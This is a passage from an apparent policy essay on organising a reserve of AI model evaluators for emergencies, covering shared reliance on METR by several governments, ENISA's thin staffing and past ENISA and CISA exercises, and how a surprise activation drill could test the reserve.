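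That still wouldn't prevent several countries from counting on the same evaluators. The Decoder reported that METR works with Britain's AI Security Institute, gives technical support to the EU's AI Office, and belongs to an American government consortium. If a widely used model failed everywhere at once, three governments might call the same few people at the same time. They could agree beforehand to share the results of one inquiry instead of each requesting its own.

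A reserve can also have too few coordinators. ENISA has four permanent posts for this work and relies mostly on temporary staff. It has trouble recruiting senior people on temporary contracts, and says turnover is so high that the team spends a lot of time handling arrivals and departures. An AI reserve with dozens of evaluators could still fail if the few people who knew how to activate it had just left.

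Exercises can expose these problems early. ENISA rehearsed activating incident response many times in 2025, and helped organize the first exercise in which senior EU officials tested the bloc's new plan for cyber crises. The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two AI tabletop exercises with companies in 2024 and published a playbook in January 2025. The playbook mainly covers sharing information on AI security incidents, which is only part of what a reserve would need to practise.

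In a fuller exercise, the organizers would call every evaluator at the same hour, without warning, and measure how long each took to produce a valid result. They could give some teams a broken test to see whether they noticed, and have one developer's accounts fail. They should also call the evaluators' other customers that day and ask which of them were expecting the same people.
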